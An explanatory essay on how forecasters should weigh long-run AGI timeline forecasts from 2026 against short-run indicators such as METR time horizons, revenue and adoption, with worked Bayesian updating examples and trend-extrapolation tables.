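# Long-run AI forecasts and short-run evidence: how forecasters should weigh the two

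## What are the long-run forecasts and the short-run figures, and where do they pull apart?

Researchers, companies and governments have tried for years to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Many forecasters instead estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, though each survey defines it differently. Their dates range from 2027 to the second half of the century. New figures on AI come out every few weeks, including test scores, company revenues and estimates of how much people use AI at work. How much those figures should change a forecast for 2040 or 2050 is disputed, partly because people who disagree about the distant dates often agree about next year's test scores.

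### What a timeline is

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated milestone. It assigns a probability to each year in some range, and the rest to the milestone arriving later or never. People usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. Two forecasters may both give a median of 2050, but one may be nearly sure of 2045 to 2055 while the other would be unsurprised by 2032 or 2090. Their forecasts have very different implications for someone planning for the 2030s.

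The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) supplies a real case. In April and May 2026 the institute (FRI for short) asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, when AGI would come. The experts' median was 2050. But they also put 25% on 2039 or earlier, and reached 75% only in 2065. All of these figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100 in the first place, to which the median expert gave 80%. Multiplying through leaves about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds year without that assumption falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since the inputs are medians of separate answers.)

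Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of twenty events and about fourteen occur, she is well calibrated. If only nine occur, she was probably overconfident, but no single event could have shown that. A long-run AI forecast such as "AGI by 2040" resolves only once, and either result is consistent with having given it 30%. Anyone who wants to check a forecaster's calibration before 2040 has to use her record on questions that resolve sooner, and hope that her skill on those carries over.

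### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones using a model of AI research that its members adjust by judgement. It published its spring figures in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new ones in November. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, has long argued for later dates. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published Erdil's current dates with a debate, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). All figures below from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, come second-hand from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026).

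| Forecast | What has to exist | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, April | Automated coder: a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Daniel Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
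| Metaculus, early 2026, from TechBullion | "AGI", with no criteria alongside | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Erdil, November, from Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AGI: a system on sale that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Superforecasters 2047, experts 2050, if before 2100 |

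The AI Futures rows look out of order because the harder milestone has the earlier date. In April Kokotajlo, the group's director, expected AI to replace programmers in mid-2028. By November he and his colleagues expected it to replace researchers in 2027. As late as August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported hardly any change.

The biggest reason for the jump was a report released on 5 November by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Its researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they judged that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI's own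 help with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so a large move in a long-run forecast rests on a short-run figure that outsiders mostly cannot check. Not everyone's forecast moved as far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and possibly far under.

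### How much of the spread comes from definitions

A good part of the gap between the forecasts comes from how they define their targets. A superhuman AI researcher that was unreleased and very expensive to run could meet Lifland and colleagues' definition but fail FRI's test on both price and availability. FRI's question also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may happen some time after AGI arrives. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a forecaster who shared all their technical views but expected a long pause would name a later year.

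Kokotajlo and Erdil seem to disagree less when they answer the same question than the dates "2027" and "2040" suggest. Asked how likely it is that an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI at an accelerating pace) will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gives around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. The difference is real, but Patel reports that both men regard it as not huge.

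Different definitions cannot explain all of the spread, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed a 2025 survey in which the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, asked 421 people for forecasts. Half of them expected "high-level machine intelligence" by 2030, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including robotics. That definition is harder to meet than FRI's, yet the date is twenty years earlier. Forecasts evidently depend a lot on who answers, since the AI Digest recruited mainly through X and its own newsletter, and most respondents were fairly junior people with an interest in AI risk.

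AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the survey's median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. That is later than the FRI experts' date for AGI, even though AGI would seem to be the larger achievement. Todd adds that an AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take years. The AI Impacts and FRI surveys polled different people about sixteen months apart, so their medians are not directly comparable.

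Some forecasts don't define what they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks what anyone will grade that prediction against.

### Five families of short-run indicator

A short-run indicator is a quantity that people can observe within about two years. Those used in arguments about timelines fall into five groups: capability, reliability, adoption, revenue and productivity.

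The most watched measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR establishes how long skilled people need for tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The model itself may finish a three-hour task in minutes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By July the best models' 50% horizons had reached the upper limit of what METR's task set could measure, and Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, could say only that these models often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. He also points out that the people METR uses for comparison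 are new to the code. An employee who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time on some tasks, so the same model would look much weaker if compared with such employees.

Reliability is how often a system gets an entire job right. The AA-Briefcase test gives models a month's worth of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganized files and stakeholders who want different things. Wiblin reports that in July the leading model, Claude Fable, completed everything in a task about 3% of the time, though it did many of the parts well.

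Adoption is the extent to which people use AI. Todd reports that people used AI on 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that most forecasters had expected 4%.

Public revenue figures are usually run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year. Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion in May 2026 means it took in a little under $4 billion in a month, but it had not yet booked $47 billion in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $100 billion by July.

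Productivity, the output from a given amount of work, is the hardest to measure. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that each of its staff was shipping eight times as much code as eighteen months earlier. But the company was counting its own code, and more code does not necessarily mean more finished products. Across the economy, Todd saw no large effect on GDP or employment as of October.

### Impressive and useful

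Someone who follows only the time horizon and someone who follows only GDP will form opposite impressions of the same year. Patel (2025) described this split in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writing that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. As part of his case, he pointed out that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build environments where models could practice particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this effort would make little sense if a system that learns on the job as people do were close.

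Epoch AI compared the remark with the AI Digest survey and found that it mostly fits. The median respondent forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts of AI's effects in the wider world were more mixed, and respondents overestimated public concern about AI. Revenue did not fit the remark. Respondents expected a combined run rate of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. If customers' spending is a guide to usefulness, AI's usefulness grew faster than a group with notably short timelines had predicted. One survey is limited evidence, but it shows that "useful" covers several things that can change at different rates.

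Most of the remaining tension arises because the figures measure different things. Benchmark tasks tend to have a clear goal and quick feedback, and they rarely overlap, whereas a real AI research project may involve millions of lines of code and many things going on at once. A model can master the benchmark tasks while an employer still needs a person for the rest of the job, and in that case the benchmark score and the flat employment figure are both correct. Timing also matters, because the 5.7% adoption figure dates from the end of 2025, before the models behind the newest capability scores came out.

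A person with long timelines can accept fast benchmark progress if she thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy for the milestone she is forecasting. Epoch AI describes disagreement about this as a crucial difference between Lifland, who has short timelines, and Erdil. The FRI panel's forecasts also show this gap between benchmarks and the milestone. The median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, but both groups put AGI roughly two decades after that point. A high score in 2027 would hardly contradict their forecasts, because they already expect something close to it. Their long timelines come from what they think lies between that score and AGI.

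It is just as coherent to expect the reverse, an early milestone with little economic change at first. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and also expected most of the economy to carry on more or less as normal for a while. Patel has since reached a similar view. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, after considering what AI's progress in fields with checkable answers implies for AI research, he expected it by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Eleven days later he still held that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive at work as a result (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). If he is right on both counts, adoption and GDP figures could stay unremarkable until shortly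 before superintelligence arrives, and would give little warning of it.

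## How much should a year of new data move a forecast for 2040?

If Patel is right that GDP may look ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives, an ordinary GDP figure for 2027 should barely move his forecast. Someone who expects years of visible economic upheaval first should treat the same figure as a reason to expect superintelligence later. They respond differently because they disagree about how likely ordinary GDP would be if superintelligence were near.

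Bayes' rule, the part of probability theory that deals with changing beliefs in response to evidence, makes this exact. A forecaster writes down at least two rival models of AI progress and gives each a probability before she sees the new data (its prior). Then she asks how probable the new observation is under each model. Dividing one answer by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and she multiplies her old odds by it:

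new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

### Two models and one indicator

A hypothetical forecaster at the start of 2024 gives 50% probability to each of two simple models. Under the fast model, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year that begins without it. Under the slow model, the chance is 3%. Together, the models imply a median wait of 7.3 years and a 69% chance of AGI by the end of 2040.

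Three years pass without AGI. Under the fast model, the probability of this was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and under the slow model it was about 91%. The likelihood ratio of fast to slow is 0.56, so the forecaster's even odds become 0.56 to 1, which is a 36% probability for the fast model. Her median forecast for AGI is now 10.5 years away.

Suppose the forecaster learns at the start of 2027 that AI systems have passed a demanding test of research work. She thinks this had a probability of 0.5 under the fast model and 0.2 under the slow one. The ratio is 2.5, so her odds on the fast model rise from 0.56 to 1.40, which is a probability of 58%. If the systems had failed, the ratio would have been 0.5 divided by 0.8, and the fast model's probability would have fallen to 26%.

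| What the forecaster has seen | Fast model | Median further wait | AGI by the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of 2024) | 50% | 7.3 years | 69% |
| Three years without AGI (start of 2027) | 36% | 10.5 years | 57% |
| The same, and the systems pass the test | 58% | 6.0 years | 70% |
| The same, and the systems fail the test | 26% | 13.7 years | 51% |

In this example, one fairly good indicator moves the 2040 forecast by 13 or 14 points. Another year with no AGI and no other news would lower the forecast from 57% to 52%, and it would take nearly five such years to cancel out the effect of the passed test.

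A ratio of about 2.5 is enough for forecasters to make large revisions. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt reports raising his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, which multiplies the odds by a little over 2. He also calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", which is a reason not to read much into the exact figure.

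An indicator doesn't change the forecast if both models say it is equally likely. If the forecaster had given the passed test a probability of 0.9 under each model, the ratio would have been 1 and she would have stayed at 36%. Wiblin treats METR's time horizons this way. He finds it impressive that the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every four months in the first half of 2026, but he had expected that, so he didn't change his timeline.

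He also describes a harder case. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and on it Claude Mythos made about six months' progress in three. AI progress might have permanently sped up, or Anthropic might just have trained a much larger model, in which case the old pace would resume. A jump was likely under either explanation, so it did little to distinguish them. The next two months were more informative, because progress returned to roughly its old rate, which fits the one-off explanation better. Wiblin warned in July that two data points could not settle the question, and METR's finding in November of a speed-up at Anthropic has reopened it.

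### Years without AGI

The forecaster in the example lost confidence in the fast model before any indicator came in, only because nothing had happened. Anyone can make this adjustment from a published set of percentiles, without a model. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates the gap between AI that can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outdoes the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under one year, 50% that it will be under four and 75% that it will be under ten. Suppose the first kind of AI arrives and four years pass without the second. That rules out the shorter gaps, which held half of his probability. The other half splits evenly at the ten-year mark, so his median for the remaining wait should now be six years, up from four at the outset.

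The expected wait grows like this only when the distribution has a long tail. If a forecaster puts all her probability on AGI arriving between 2029 and 2031, her expected wait shrinks with each year that passes without AGI, until 2031 ends and her forecast is ruled out. The worked example also holds each model's yearly chance constant. In a more realistic fast model, the chance might start low and rise as AI takes over more of the research, so a few early years without AGI would be much weaker evidence against it.

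A year without a major AI milestone also counts against some forecasts far more than others. In November the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about 20% to AGI by 2039, or perhaps 2% a year. If 2027 passes without either milestone, the first group will have given that outcome a probability of about 50%, and the second about 98%. The ratio is about 0.5, so an onlooker who had trusted the two groups equally should cut her trust in the first from a half to roughly a third. This treats the two milestones as the same, though they differ slightly. It also assumes, as the AI Futures forecast does, that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If development were paused for a year, a 2027 without either milestone would be almost worthless as evidence.

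Another year of data can make a forecaster less certain. When a reader asked whether the data from 2026 should shrink the uncertainty about when AI will replace programmers, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". But it added that if timelines seemed to be getting longer, the uncertainty could easily grow, because the probability would spread over more distant years. For the two-model forecaster, the middle half of the distribution covers about 21 years at the start of 2024. It widens to about 28 after three years without AGI, but passing the test narrows it to 16.

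### Christiano's 90th percentile

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has also worked for the US government, wrote in March 2026, speaking only for himself, that "We are now around the 90th percentile of my AI timelines from 2021." Wiblin quotes this easily misread remark with a bracketed addition that the same holds for Christiano's timelines from 2019.

A percentile of a timeline is normally a date. On that reading, Christiano was 90% sure in 2021 that transformative AI would arrive by about now, and it hasn't. He would have to scale up the remaining 10% of his forecast to 100%, which would move his median to his old 95th percentile. The two-model forecaster reaches her 90th percentile after 53 years. If it hasn't arrived by then, she would give the fast model less than one chance in ten thousand and expect to wait another 23 years. Forecasters in that position should be asking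 why it is taking so much longer than they expected.

But Christiano goes on to write that there are now enough signs that a relatively fast takeoff could start very soon, and that timelines of one to four years are consistent with existing trends. Being 90% sure of transformative AI by 2026 would also have been a very unusual view in 2021. Around that time, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, on Cold Takes, gave it a probability of a little over 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060, and Karnofsky thought he had to defend even those figures. Much more plausibly, Christiano means that AI in 2026 has got further than he expected in about 90% of the futures he considered in 2021, which puts the present at the fast end of his old range. This is an inference from the context, since the sentence alone could have either meaning.

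The passage of time has ruled out only arrival before March 2026, which was probably a small part of his 2021 forecast. The state of the technology has ruled out much more, because AI is no longer as weak as it was in many of the futures he considered possible, and many of his later dates presumably depended on those futures. But a fast start followed by a slowdown is still possible. Wiblin says he agrees with Christiano's statement, and in the same piece he still sees a "very real chance" of waiting until the mid-2030s, partly because by 2030 the AI industry will be buying such a large share of the world's chips that it can't keep expanding its share at the same rate.

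Christiano also wrote that there are no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI *isn't* coming soon, and that "we" are flying blind. Losing a reason to doubt short timelines makes them more probable than they were while the reason held, but it doesn't make them likely. The best models would reach the top of METR's task set whether AGI is two years away or fifteen, and after that the measure can't be used to distinguish between the two. Similarly, "consistent with existing trends" means that the trends are reasonably probable if AGI is one to four years away. A likelihood ratio also requires their probability if AGI is fifteen years away, which he doesn't give.

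By November Christiano had become more specific. TheZvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano sees no evidence for a slowdown in the next four years and thinks another ten years of progress before any slowdown is "reasonably likely". Both reports fit the fast-end reading of the March remark.

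Christiano's forecast is also more exposed to a single year's evidence than the fast model in the worked example, which gives AGI only a 20% chance in any one year. A year with no superintelligence and no deliberate slowdown has a probability of about 67% on Christiano's figure and 97% under the slow model, so it would multiply the odds of his view against the slow model by about 0.69. A quiet year lowers the fast model's odds less, multiplying them by 0.82. It still wouldn't refute Christiano's view, since he considers that outcome more likely than not.

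### Updates that a forecaster can see coming

Before the research test results came in, the two-model forecaster could calculate how each result would change her probability for the fast model. That probability was 36%, so the chance of a pass was 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.2, or about 31%. A pass would raise her probability to 58%, and a failure would lower it to 26%. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each result, is the same 36% she held before the test.

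This always happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky derives the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis H and any possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. Spee saw that if a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had kept her there. Forecasters reason in much the same way if they treat each passed benchmark as a step towards AGI and each failed one as a gap that the next model will fill.

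The rule covers the size of updates as well as their direction. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. In the example, a 31% chance of rising 22 points balances a 69% chance of falling 10 points. Someone with long timelines should therefore expect to become slightly more confident in them in most years and much less confident in a few.

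So if a forecaster expects next year's data to push her towards shorter timelines, she should shorten them now. Many forecasters updated in November after METR's report from inside Anthropic, and thezvi accuses them of having failed to do this. He asks what they had expected from the report, and says they should have made many of these updates months earlier.

The arithmetic partly supports his complaint. If a forecaster is 90% sure that she will see some result, then seeing it can multiply her probability for any hypothesis by at most 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.11. A 36% probability could rise to at most 40%. Anyone who made a big move in November was either quite unsure beforehand what METR would find or had put off an update that was already due. Being unsure was at least defensible, because Anthropic's earlier claims were about itself and an outside team might have found that much of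 the speed-up wasn't real. Still, in August Lifland and colleagues had reported feeling "somewhat more confident" in timelines that had barely changed, and three months later they changed them a lot. This will occasionally happen to a careful forecaster, but if it keeps happening, and always in the same direction, there is a problem with how she forecasts.

Revisions should go both ways over time. The AI Futures Project seems to have had this in mind when it subtitled its spring forecast "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A single reversal doesn't prove much, but statisticians can test a long series of revisions for excessive movement.

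Optimists and pessimists can still both sincerely expect the next batch of data to help their side. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* describes this symmetry. Suppose an onlooker gives the fast and slow models 50% each and is about to see the result of the research test. Someone certain of the fast model will expect the onlooker's confidence in it to rise to 55% on average, and someone certain of the slow model will expect the same for that model. The onlooker, who doesn't know which model is right, expects no change on average.

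She should still want to see the result. The philosopher Brian Skyrms compares the value of acting now with the value of running a free experiment and then acting. Suppose a government can launch a costly programme that gains 10 units if the fast model is true and loses 10 if the slow one is. At 36% the programme loses 2.8 on average, so the government does nothing and gets zero. If it waits for the test, there is a 31% chance that it ends up at 58%, where the programme gains 1.7 on average. Waiting is worth about half a unit, even though the expected change in belief is zero. (If waiting has its own cost, as it might with AGI close, that could easily wipe out the gain.)

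### Indicators with a common cause

Suppose a second indicator arrives that also has a ratio of 2.5 on its own. If the two indicators are independent given the model, the forecaster can multiply their ratios, which raises the probability of the fast model from 36% to 78%. If the second indicator only repeats the first, it adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 58%. Most real indicators fall somewhere in between, so she needs the probability of the second *given that she has already seen the first*. If that is 0.9 under the fast model and 0.8 under the slow one, the probability of the fast model should rise from 58% to 61%.

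Wiblin lists five things from the first half of 2026 that made him expect AGI sooner: useful AI agents arrived about a year early, AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had forecast, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, Mythos jumped ahead of the trend, and running models for longer on each task cost less than he had thought. These plainly aren't independent. Good coding agents are a big reason customers spend so much, and they also write much of Anthropic's code. Wiblin suspects that a jump in Anthropic's internal figures came mostly from its switch to Mythos, which is already on the list. If all five were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 2.5, they would raise the two-model forecaster's probability from 36% to 98%.

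He seems to allow for this, at least roughly. After also counting AI's continued trouble with messy real-world work as evidence against a shorter timeline, he shortened his by only about one year. In the worked example, cutting the median from 10.5 years to 9.5 takes a combined ratio of only 1.2. His own distribution has a different shape, so that figure is only a comparison, but it is far below the product of the five ratios.

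Other people's forecasts can also repeat evidence a reader has already counted. Lifland and colleagues explain that the original AI Futures model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would replace programmers. A reader who shortens her timeline because of METR's chart, then shortens it again because the AI Futures Project has shortened its own, may be counting the same measurements twice.

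### A model that nobody in the argument holds

The calculation so far assumes that one of the two models is true. In a third model, AI becomes very good at research problems with checkable answers, but AGI needs something that current methods don't supply. Under this model, the chance of AGI is only 1% a year, but the chance of AI passing the test is 90%. At the start of 2024, the forecaster puts 40% on the fast model, 40% on the slow one and 20% on the third.

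After three years without AGI, her median is about 17 more years. When the systems then pass the test, her median rises to about 23, because the probability of the third model doubles from 25% to 50%, while that of the fast model rises only from 27% to 29%. The observation that made her expect AGI sooner in the two-model example now makes her expect it later, even though it is exactly as likely under the fast and slow models as before.

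Forecasters disagree about how much weight the third model deserves. Wiblin says that after years of work on large language models, it is still unclear how far training on checkable tasks improves performance on tasks that are hard to check. If the improvement carries over strongly, something like the fast model looks right; otherwise, the third model does.

The debate about AI agents in late 2025 shows how forecasters can be surprised when they consider too few hypotheses. According to Wiblin, much of the debate that autumn rested on the assumption that agents would stay too unreliable for serious work until there was a major advance, such as models that could keep learning on the job. By December programmers were handing whole projects to agents, and as far as he could tell there had been no such advance. More computing power and more of the existing training methods had apparently been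 enough. Many people on both sides could have updated correctly between "the advance comes soon" and "the advance comes late" and still been surprised. It seems wise to keep some probability for "none of the above", and to raise it when something happens that was unlikely under every hypothesis on the list.

### Are the likelihoods invented?

The probabilities in the worked example are made up, and those in real arguments mostly are too. We have no set of past civilisations that reached AGI, so nobody can count how many passed a given test ten years beforehand. A critic can reasonably say that the forecaster made up 0.5 and 0.2 and put them through a formula, and that the resulting 58% looks like a finding but is really just a feeling. Worse, she may have picked the numbers after seeing the result, in which case she can reach any answer she likes.

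The forecaster can check part of this by varying the numbers. Only the ratio matters, so 0.05 and 0.02 would give the same result as 0.5 and 0.2. If the true ratio is anywhere between 1.5 and 4, the passed test raises her probability of AGI by 2040 from 57% to somewhere between 63% and 77%. She can trust that the probability should rise, but should give only a rough range for how much. If she can't say whether the ratio is above or below 1, the indicator is no use to her, and she should find that out before she spends a year watching it.

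Another objection is that a theory of AGI may have no implications for the indicator. Someone who thinks AGI will require a new kind of system could say that revenue from today's chatbots is a separate subject, and that nobody should assign her a likelihood for it. She is right that her theory doesn't fix one, but if she also believes that AI short of AGI will never transform the economy, some level of revenue would surprise her. That level may be very high, so that $100 billion a year would barely change her view but $10 trillion would change it a lot. If so, she should say so, because an opponent who hears only that revenue is irrelevant will assume that no figure could change her mind.

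The better reason to state made-up likelihoods is that they show where people disagree. In May, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points, and Wiblin found this ambiguous as evidence about AGI. He assumes that AI will become superhuman at mathematics anyway, because answers there are easy to check, so in his terms the result was likely whether AGI is near or far.

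Christiano drew a much stronger conclusion from October, when, by his account, AI produced more mathematical advances than the previous decade had. BetaKit reports that he called this "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people and asked what would follow if the same thing happened in machine learning. In his November lectures, published as Christiano (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he forecast much faster progress within a year or two because he expects AI to begin automating AI research the way it has automated mathematics.

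The two men were talking about different events, and October may well have moved Wiblin too. But suppose each wrote down the probability of a surge in mathematics if AGI is near and if it is far off. Both might put 0.9 if it is near. If it is far off, Wiblin's reasoning suggests something like 0.8 and Christiano's perhaps 0.3, because Christiano thinks machine learning research is a lot like mathematics and would find it odd if AI transformed one and left the other unchanged for a decade. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is about how much AI research resembles mathematics. Christiano concedes that AI research is messier and that shortages of computing power hold it back more.

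## How far ahead can a trend in AI capability be extended?

Wiblin kept his timeline unchanged when AI's time horizon kept doubling every four months, because he had expected the trend to continue. Every forecaster who relies on METR's time-horizon chart has to decide what the trend is and how long it will last. Four months is one of several doubling times that people have estimated from the same measurements.

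### Fitting a doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double, however large it already is. If the horizon is H₀ today and the doubling time is D, then after a time t it will be

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Growth with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a chart where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling. METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date on such a chart and finds the line that passes closest to the points.

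Two data points are enough for a rough estimate of the trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 at 214 minutes, a difference of 5.9 doublings. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, so the horizon doubled about every 4.9 months. But METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 5.7 months at the low end and 4.1 at the high end.

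A line through many models is less sensitive to one bad measurement, but it depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR's January table has three answers:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 747 days |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 497 days |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 337 days |

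The last column starts from METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A working month is 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12. AI would manage tasks of that length in January 2027, June 2027 or February 2028, depending on the window.

No window of past data is obviously right for fitting a trend. A long window averages out noise, but it includes years when progress may have been slower for reasons that no longer apply. A short window contains few models. METR had re-estimated only 14 models on its new set of tasks, and it gave an interval for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) but not for the doubling time since 2024. The estimate also depends on the tasks. METR's older set gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, while the newer set gave 131 days with mostly the same models.

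The long window has at least had a fair test, and its forecast was too low. When Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, they reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and added that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 3.3 hours a year later, but METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a lower bound of 5 hours.

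A forecast of dramatic acceleration in 2025 would have been wrong for part of the year. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on the tasks METR was then using. He put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, compared with 185 for 2024, so progress had sped up, but by much less than those arguments suggested.

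### How well does anyone know the starting point?

To find a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The probability that the model completes a task which takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit can behave strangely. Models sometimes fail very easy tasks, and the curve has to flatten to allow for this, which pushes h up. In March METR (2026) showed the effect by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This is strictly better than the model's real performance, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

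METR also corrected a mistake that month. Its software had included a penalty term that made all the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress. The choice of tasks matters more, often shifting horizon estimates by a factor of two in either direction. METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Of the 31 that took eight hours or more, it had timed people on just five and used estimates for the others.

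The journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. With the since-2023 doubling time, month-long tasks are 662 days away if the trend starts from the bottom of that range and 175 days away if it starts from the top. That 487-day gap is wider than the 410 days between the fastest and slowest windows in the table. For longer tasks, the choice of window matters more than the starting point, because an error in the starting point shifts every later date by the same amount, while the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling. For tasks that take a person a working year, the fastest and slowest windows give dates about 800 days apart.

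METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 110 days.

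This is a second, looser test of the three windows. Starting from a time horizon of 12 hours in February, the trend since 2024 reaches 40 hours, a working week, in July, the trend since 2023 in September, and the trend since 2019 in January 2027. Reaching 40 hours by November fits either of the faster trends and is early for the slowest. The test is looser because METR changed its tasks in between, and the new tasks may be easier or harder for AI than their length suggests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding.

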